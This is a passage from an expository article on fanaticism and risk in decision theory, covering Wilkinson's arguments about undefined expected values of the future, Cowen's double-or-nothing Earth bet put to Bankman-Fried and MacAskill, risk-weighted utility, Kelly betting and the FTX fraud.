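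Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, are willing to accept results like this. They hold that Dutch book arguments, on which people are irrational if a series of individually attractive choices leaves them with a sure loss, fail in infinite cases. They conclude that a reasonable person's utility function may be unbounded. One of their reasons is that when there are infinitely many strategies, each may be worse than some other, so nobody can be blamed for choosing a bad one. Russell and Isaacs reply that Lin could have stayed at home, which was a perfectly good strategy.

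The other reason does apply to Lin, who reasons correctly at each stage and loses only because she cannot bind her future self to make the swap. But that excuse has nothing to do with infinity. People who violate Savage's original principle could use it too, and many decision theorists accept that principle partly because violating it leads to sure losses. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also argues that the excuse has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected. A fanatic who relies on it can hardly object that people who ignore small chances can lose money through a series of trades.

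Russell and Isaacs's argument allows infinite value. In their example, going to the aquarium is infinitely better for Maggie than going to the park, so any chance of the aquarium, however small, is better than a certain trip to the park. If the aquarium, the park and home are the only outcomes, Maggie never violates the extended principle. The principle does rule out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, and fanaticism implies that such a sequence exists.

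### Digging in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* also gives the Indology argument for fanaticism, which depends on what a person could expect to learn. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some long shot is no better than some sure good, however large the long shot's prize. Suppose also that the value of what happened in the ancient Indus Valley is uncertain enough, and independent of both options. Then, as in Wilkinson's example about ancient Egypt, the long shot plus the value of the Indus Valley stochastically dominates the sure good plus that value, so the long shot is better when everything is taken into account.

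But years of research could settle what happened there. The value of the Indus Valley would then be a known constant, and adding the same constant to both options should not change their ranking. So whatever the research found, the long shot would be no better than the sure good. Someone who denies fanaticism must prefer the long shot before the research, while knowing that every possible discovery would remove that preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

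This judgment rests on a principle Russell calls negative reflection: if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to a question, then X is not better than Y. Russell proves that this principle, which sounds hard to deny, implies that fanaticism is false when combined with stochastic dominance. Both principles are premises of the Indology argument.

The proof compares the generalized St. Petersburg gamble, X, with a gamble Y that uses a separate coin and always pays one step further up the sequence, so that it gives x2 for heads on flip 1, x3 for heads on flip 2, and so on. Y stochastically dominates X, so Y is better. But once we learn how Y's coin landed, Y is worth just one payoff in the sequence, and X, which is still unplayed, is better than any of those payoffs. Y is therefore not better than X whatever we learn, and by negative reflection it is not better at all. The contradiction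 disappears only if there is no such sequence of payoffs, which means that fanaticism is false. The premises of the Indology argument cannot all be true, and anyone moved by the appeal to future research has a reason to reject fanaticism.

Negative reflection also causes problems when goods are hard to compare. Suppose neither a three-day hike nor a moving one-person show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to one does not make it better than the other. Two gambles depend on the same coin toss. The first gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. The second gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker, so it is better by stochastic dominance. But it is not better given heads or given tails. Anyone who thinks some goods are incomparable in this way must give up negative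 reflection or stochastic dominance, even without infinite gambles.

A fanatic can fall back on Savage's finite principle, which is consistent with fanaticism. Russell shows that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, the irrelevance of known constants and a few further assumptions, implies fanaticism about goods or about evils. An example shows how hard it is to avoid both. Let n happy lives have a utility of −1/2^n, which rises from −1 toward 0. Adding one life to every outcome halves every utility, so all rankings stay the same. Because utility never exceeds 0, fanaticism about goods is ruled out. But if negative values of n stand for lives of misery, 10 such lives have a utility of −1,024 and 20 have a utility of about −1 million. Utility has no lower limit, so a tiny chance of enough misery is worse than any given amount of misery for certain.

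So a principle about learning refutes fanaticism when it covers infinitely many possible answers but helps support it when it covers only finitely many. Both versions have the same usual motivation, that one should not make a choice that every possible discovery would overturn. This favors the opponents of fanaticism, though they must then accept either that known events far away can change which option is better or that a gain in one place cannot always make up for a loss in another.

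### Why the future might have no expected value

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that undefined expectations also arise outside invented games. He considers three claims that together support longtermism: a life matters equally whenever it is lived, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all its lives, and the best prospect is the one with the highest expected value. If the future has no expected value, these claims imply that no option is ever better than any other, even when the choice is whether to save a child.

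A quick argument for this conclusion is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with moral value as the prize, and that any positive probability of this is enough. Wilkinson is not convinced. Perhaps we know that nobody will play one, and even if ruling out any particular outcome is overconfident, ruling out a particular pattern of probabilities may not be.

Wilkinson's main argument concerns the time after our evidence about particular events runs out, which might be a thousand or a billion years away. By then, life may have spread to many separate clusters. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant clusters will eventually be unable to affect each other, so a disaster in one cannot reach the rest. Wilkinson supposes that each cluster has a constant chance per year of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding another. He also assumes that total value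 is proportional to the combined number of years that all the clusters last, and that an average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad.

He replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one, the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is a/(b + |v|√|v|) for positive constants a and b. Multiplying a large value by 100 makes the probability of exceeding it only about ten times smaller, so each hundredfold step adds roughly ten times as much to the expected value as the step before. Good futures contribute infinity and bad ones minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined, as in the Pasadena game.

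Wilkinson argues that if the model has any positive probability, however small, the whole future lacks an expected value, whatever the other models imply. He grants that endless growth may be physically impossible, or that some catastrophe could destroy every cluster at once, but replies that we do not know that either is true. He also drops the assumption that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. In the Skewed Aquila game, one side is more likely than the other, and the expected value is still undefined.

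### How much depends on the probabilities

Wilkinson has to assume some chance of a vast bad future. If an average cluster-year were certain to be good, the expected value of the future would be infinite instead of undefined. But any chance of a vast bad future is enough, and that is easy to grant.

The rates at which clusters die out and multiply matter more. The formula behind Wilkinson's model has the slow decline of the Aquila game only if the two rates are exactly equal. If clusters die out faster than they multiply, very large futures become exponentially unlikely and the expected total is finite. If the death rate exceeds the founding rate by one in a million per year, for instance, the expected total is a million cluster-years for each initial cluster. If clusters multiply faster than they die out, there is a positive chance that life never ends, which is one half when the founding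 rate is twice the death rate. The expected total is then not finite because one possible outcome is infinite, and Wilkinson meant to set such cases aside.

Uncertainty about the rates can restore his conclusion. Suppose a person thinks that clusters die out faster than they multiply, but spreads their confidence evenly over every possible gap between the rates, down to zero. Halving the gap doubles the expected number of cluster-years. Gaps between a quarter and half of a millionth are half as likely as gaps between half a millionth and one millionth, so the two ranges add the same amount to the expected total. The same holds for each smaller range, so the total is infinite, as in the original coin game. If equally vast good and bad futures are possible, the expected value is again undefined. The expected value would be finite if the person's confidence fell fast enough as the gap approached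 zero.

Whether the future has an expected value thus depends on how quickly the probability of ever larger futures declines. If the chance of a future at least as large as v fell in proportion to 1/v² instead of 1/√v, the expected value would exist. By Wilkinson's definition, our evidence about particular events runs out before the period in question, so we can hardly use it to determine which rate is right. He calls the model very speculative, though it does give a physical reason to take slowly declining probabilities seriously, which the mere possibility of a Pasadena game does not. His objection to the quick argument still has some force here, because someone could give every possible size of future a positive probability but give none to this pattern.

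### Repairing expected value

One response is to use a utility function that flattens out for both very good and very bad futures. Wilkinson's example is the square root of value. It narrowly fails for the Aquila game, because every tenfold increase in value still adds about the same amount to the expected utility on both the good and bad sides. A cube root works for this game, and a function bounded above and below works for any game. Wilkinson would rather not choose an attitude to risk just to make a sum converge, and looks for a way to extend expected value theory instead.

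He tests each proposal on five choices. In the table, "no verdict" means the theory cannot compare the options when the far future resembles an Aquila game.

| Choice | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Relative invariant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals, with the same prospects for the future | Equal | No verdict | Equal |
| Save a child now or do nothing, with the same far future | Save the child | No verdict | Save the child |
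| Make a good far future more likely relative to a bad one | Do it | No verdict | Do it |
| Make long-term survival more likely | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on whether the future is skewed toward good or bad |
| Several of these changes at once | No verdict | No verdict | Gives a verdict |

Relative expectation is a version of Colyvan's method that compares two options' outcomes at each percentile, such as the median of one with the median of the other. It fails for extinction risk, as it did for the bonus tickets, because the options differ in how likely they are to lead to the problematic game. Weak expectation, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed, values an option at the average payoff that a long enough series of independent repetitions would almost certainly approach. This gives the Pasadena game a value of about 0.69, but in the Aquila game the average does not converge.

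Wilkinson proposes Invariant Value Theory, in which we rank an option's outcomes from worst to best, remove the worst 1% and the best 1%, and calculate the expected value of the rest. We then repeat the calculation removing only 0.1% from each end, then 0.01%, and so on. If the results approach a finite limit, that limit is the option's value. The Aquila game is worth 0 because its good and bad halves cancel at every stage. To deal with all five choices, Wilkinson applies the same trimming to the percentile-by-percentile differences between two options.

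Wilkinson defends trimming both ends equally, which may seem arbitrary, on the grounds that no other method always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. More seriously, the theory violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change their ranking. Independence is among the usual grounds for expected value theory, so the revision loses part of that theory's appeal. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps independence must violate another very plausible condition.

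If the far future is a Skewed Aquila game in which good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, then any increase in the probability of survival, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. This conclusion is more extreme than fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance is worth taking if the prize is large enough, because here the prize is always large enough. Wilkinson expects every faithful extension of expected value theory to imply the same ranking, because the difference between the two options is itself like a St. Petersburg game.

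If bad futures are even slightly more likely than good ones of the same size, the theory implies that raising the probability of survival is worse than forgoing any finite benefit. If the two are equally likely, it implies that survival makes no difference. Someone whose confidence that the average life in the very distant future will be good falls from 50.1% to 49.9% must therefore switch from putting human survival ahead of every present good to opposing it, no matter how large a finite benefit they must give up to do so.

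## Double-or-nothing bets on the world and risk aversion

The best-known recent version of the problem comes from a podcast episode, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). On 6 January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Bankman-Fried accepted the label of a fairly pure Benthamite, after Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles on it by expected value alone. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

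Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths were in universes that do not interact. If they shared a universe, people from the first Earth might eventually have settled the second, so the copy would add less than it seems to. Cowen told him to hold that constant and asked whether the St. Petersburg paradox led him "into nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that it did not necessarily do so, because it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never plainly said yes in this exchange, although Cowen later summarized his answer that way.

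When Bankman-Fried was asked which implications of his view he could not accept, he said that infinity troubled him but did not name a limit. He said the math works well when all the numbers are finite but becomes difficult when they are not.

### Playing on

Let the present Earth be worth 1 unit and an empty world 0, and suppose that each win doubles the total.

| Rounds planned | Value if every round is won | Chance that the world survives | Expected value |
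|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 6 in 10^30 | 7.2 |
| No end | – | 0 | 0 |

Each extra round raises the expected value by 2%, so a risk-neutral player always prefers to play one more. But a player who never stops loses the world with probability 1, so choices that each look right on their own add up to the worst plan available. Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any plan with a fixed end, since ten rounds do offer a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths, but it fails if "keep on playing" means playing forever.

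A single St. Petersburg ticket has infinite expected value, but in Cowen's game every plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds has finite expected value, and no plan is best.

A player can still turn Cowen's game into the St. Petersburg game by quitting with probability 1/51 after each win. This is the same as choosing the number of rounds, n, in advance with probability 0.02 × 1.02^(−n). A plan of n rounds has an expected value of 1.02^n Earths, so each possible n adds 0.02 to the overall expected value, which is therefore infinite. The player ends up with 2^n Earths with probability 0.02/2^n, which amounts to a 2% chance of a St. Petersburg ticket with Earths as prizes and a 98% chance of ruin. A risk-neutral player must prefer this to keeping the Earth for certain.

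### How much curvature it takes to refuse

One way to justify refusing the bet is to deny that two Earths are twice as good as one. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, describes principles on which extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. Another is to accept that two Earths are twice as good but use a utility function that rises less than proportionally with value.

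At Cowen's odds, a slightly concave utility function can be enough reason to refuse the bet. If a world of value x has utility x^a, the bet is worth taking only if 0.51 × 2^a is greater than 1, which requires a to be above about 0.971. Someone for whom a second Earth multiplies utility by 1.95 instead of 2 will refuse.

Cowen put the same 51/49 bet to William MacAskill that July, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022). MacAskill was reluctant, and said he would need the probabilities to be quite a bit further apart. Cowen then offered him 90/10, played 200 times. The chance of winning all 200 rounds is about 7 in 10 billion. Yet a person with square-root utility, who refuses the 51/49 bet, accepts every round at 90/10, because each one multiplies expected utility by 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27.

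A person with bounded utility eventually refuses double-or-nothing bets. Take the function x/(x + k), which has a ceiling of 1 and equals one half when the world is worth k. A person with this function accepts the 51/49 bet only while x is below k/49, where utility is 2% of the ceiling, and accepts the 90/10 bet only while x is below 4k, where utility is 80% of the ceiling. MacAskill suggested that refusing an even bet commits a person to thinking the future is already close to the upper limit of value, which he thought would be hard to defend. That overstates the commitment for a bet that only doubles the world's value, since a person with this function refuses even the 51/49 bet once utility reaches 2% of the ceiling. It is closer to the truth for his own example, in which he would rather keep one blissful galaxy than take an even chance of 20 billion. Refusing that gamble means giving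 one galaxy at least half the utility of all 20 billion.

A ceiling also has to be fairly low to help much. Suppose the world is worth 8 billion lives and k is 10^60 lives. The same person then plays 161 rounds of the 51/49 bet before refusing, and the world survives them all with a probability of about 8 in 10^48. *St. Petersburg Demon*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, uses repeated doubling to cast doubt on longtermism. It makes Menger's point against logarithmic utility and concludes that at some stage one must say that no possible world is twice as good as the one already on offer. It then questions how confident anyone can be that 10^52 people are so much better than 8 billion. The question is fair, but the argument shows only that there is a ceiling somewhere, and gives no reason to put it near 8 billion rather than far above 10^52.

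People who defend taking the bet usually say that intuition misjudges the prize. A duplicate planet may well be worth less than everything that exists now and the whole future that could come from it. A prize worth twice as much might have to include an end to aging and to nearly all suffering, and risking the world on a single flip for that seems less mad. This argument helps with one or two rounds. But after ten wins, the player has to imagine a world about a thousand times as good as ours, and then one twice as good as that. A defender who doubts such a world is possible has accepted a limit on how good a world can be.

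Cowen's own view was "no way should you do it". He thinks utilitarian reasoning works for mid-sized questions such as rent control but fails at very large scales, where people cannot set aside their partiality toward themselves. MacAskill found this ad hoc and asked whether the reasoning is supposed to fail at a thousand lives, a million or a billion, since these seem to differ only in number. Bounded utility raises a similar question about where to set the bound, but it at least changes gradually and gives a definite answer for every bet.

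### Weighting the worst cases

Philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets a person be cautious without giving later Earths less utility. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and, for each better outcome, adds the improvement in utility over the outcome just below it, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person has r(p) = p. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* uses an example he credits to Buchak, r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%.

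With this function, the 51% chance in Cowen's game has a weight of about 26%. The bet to double the world is therefore worth 0.52 units, less than the 1 unit the Earth is already worth, and the person declines it. Quadruple-or-nothing at the same odds is worth 1.04 units, so the person accepts it, and keeps accepting it until the world is gone. The St. Petersburg game is worth only 3 units, but a version with prizes of 4, 16, 64, ... has infinite risk-weighted value. A one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so a prize must be more than a trillion times as good as what the person already has to outweigh it. Without a ceiling on utility, some prize is that good, so the theory is still fanatical.

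In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) object to how the theory handles mixtures. They defend an axiom called Betweenness, which says that a person who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting a random device choose between them. With r(p) = p², one sure unit is exactly as good as an even chance of 4 units or nothing. If a coin toss decides which of the two the person gets, the result is 4 units with probability 1/4, 1 unit with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. Its risk-weighted value is 9/16 + 3/16, or 0.75, compared with 1 for each original option. The person would therefore prefer either option to the coin toss, which violates Betweenness.

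Bottomley and Williamson also complain that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's theory allows attitudes to risk that vary with the stakes. For example, on Buchak's theory, if utility is proportional to lives, someone with r(p) = p² accepts the quadrupling bet whether the stake is one life or 8 billion, though it seems reasonable to be more careful with 8 billion.

### Staking a fraction

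Professional gamblers' standard answer to double-or-nothing bets is never to stake everything. John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out how much to stake. According to *A quantum double-or-nothing game* (2023), his rule for a coin that wins with probability p is to bet a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth, which is 2% when p is 0.51. The rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and so the long-run growth rate of wealth. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) reports that the mathematician Edward Thorp used the rule to size his blackjack bets in Las Vegas in the 1960s.

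A gambler who stakes 2% of their money each round at these odds typically doubles it in about 3,500 rounds. One who stakes everything each time has a higher expected wealth after any number of rounds, but is almost certainly broke by the tenth.

Peters, whose criticism of Menger came up earlier, reaches similar advice by averaging over time. He and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann described a coin flip that multiplies the stake by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the bet looks good. But a gambler who stakes all their money on every flip has 90% of it left after one head and one tail (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), and about 0.5% after 50 of each. If many people each play once and pool the results, they gain about 5%. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) sets out both cases and concludes that they don't settle whether to take a single flip, which depends on further assumptions about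 what the gambler wants.

Cowen's bet is even less suited to these methods because nobody can stake 2% of the world. A civilization with fifty Earths could risk one at a time, but people with only one must stake all of it or none. Logarithmic utility gives extinction a value of minus infinity, so it rules out any gamble with some chance of extinction, even a one-in-a-trillion chance taken for an enormous benefit. Declining the gamble also carries some chance of extinction, so every real option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them.

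The time average predicts what happens to someone who keeps playing. But a risk-neutral player already agrees that ruin is nearly certain, and thinks the unlikely prize is large enough to make up for it. Suppose a million separate Earths each play ten rounds with their own coins. About 1,190 of them survive, each 1,024 times as good as before, so the total value rises from 1 million Earths to about 1.22 million. Someone who cares only about that total has a good reason to want them to play. It is still an open question whether people with one Earth should choose as if theirs were one of a million, and neither Kelly's rule nor a time average settles it.

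### Risk aversion on behalf of others

Caution protects the world in Cowen's game because extinction is the worst outcome, but it may not when something worse than extinction is possible. Pettigrew's working paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, 2022) applies Buchak's theory to four possible futures. Value is measured in years of extremely happy human life. The last column gives each future's weight when r(p) = p^1.5, a moderate level of risk aversion at which a 50% chance of 100 units is worth about 35 units for sure.

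| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, give to one that peacefully raises it by the same amount, or do nothing. The probabilities of the other three outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. By expected value, preventing extinction is best and gains about a billion happy life-years, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. But the risk-adjusted weights count the miserable future almost five times as much as the happy one. Pettigrew finds that for exponents above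 1.5 the ranking reverses, with hastening extinction first and preventing it last.

Pettigrew does not recommend this. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the argument's assumptions about value or its consequentialism, and remains agnostic himself. In 2022 he wrote that risk-sensitive theories "do not recommend longtermist interventions", but he later softened this to say that they do not always recommend them. The result depends largely on which options are compared. His donor can affect the miserable future only by changing how likely humanity is to survive. A project that made misery less likely without ending humanity could do better than either charity by the same risk-averse standard.

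Cowen's bet also raises the question of whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together, so that if their leader falls, they all fall. She must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. They agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak has proposed a stronger principle, that someone choosing for another person should assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude unless they know that the person's own attitude is different. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens find the danger too great. He would give the cautious extra weight but no veto. Even Pettigrew's weaker principle counts against the bet, because Bankman-Fried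 answered only for himself and many of the people who would disappear would never agree to the flip.

Some decision theorists doubt that risk aversion matters much in practice, because a lifetime contains so many gambles that good and bad luck largely cancel out. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. Someone with square-root utility prefers the certain cure in a single choice, and even in a plan of 2,540 identical choices, but prefers the gamble in longer plans. He proves that people with most risk-averse attitudes will likewise prefer the higher expected value once the plan is long enough. But some decisions have stakes so high that a moderately risk-averse person will still depart from expected value, however many other gambles lie ahead. He mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons as the kind of choice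 that few people ever make.

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that longtermists should judge each public policy together with the risks that society will face later, and so should accept some policies that would be too risky in isolation. This argument can work when later gains can make up for earlier losses. In the game Cowen described, a single loss ends the series, so no later gain can make up for it, and each further round makes ruin more likely.

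### Maximization and the fraud

In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He warned that maximizing something is dangerous unless one is sure it is the right thing to maximize, and that nobody in effective altruism can be sure. He thought the movement mostly avoided this danger because its members had good judgment, not because of its ideas, which set few limits on their own. After FTX collapsed two months later, Karnofsky said he had become more worried.

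A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. At his sentencing on 28 March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as willing to "flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The wording comes from a post by the news outlet Inner City Press. Cowen (2024) reproduced the post alongside the podcast exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

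The remark concerns Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, but Kaplan went on to describe a different kind of wrong. He said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm, Alameda, was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, and that the money was not his to use. Taking it would have been wrong even if he had invested all of it safely in government bonds.

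Cowen's game also stipulates what a real gambler has to estimate. The odds are exactly 51 to 49, a win is certain to deliver the prize, and playing requires no deception. Someone who gambles with customers' deposits has to guess the odds, will probably overestimate his chances, and should count the customers' losses and the damage to the causes he supports. An honest expected-value calculation could easily have come out against the fraud. What happened at FTX is therefore weak evidence about whether risk neutrality is the correct standard for ranking gambles, though it gives some support to Karnofsky's fear about what people do when they believe they are maximizing the good. The objection to risk neutrality in the podcast exchange is that a risk-neutral player should always accept another round, and that objection does not depend on what happened at FTX.
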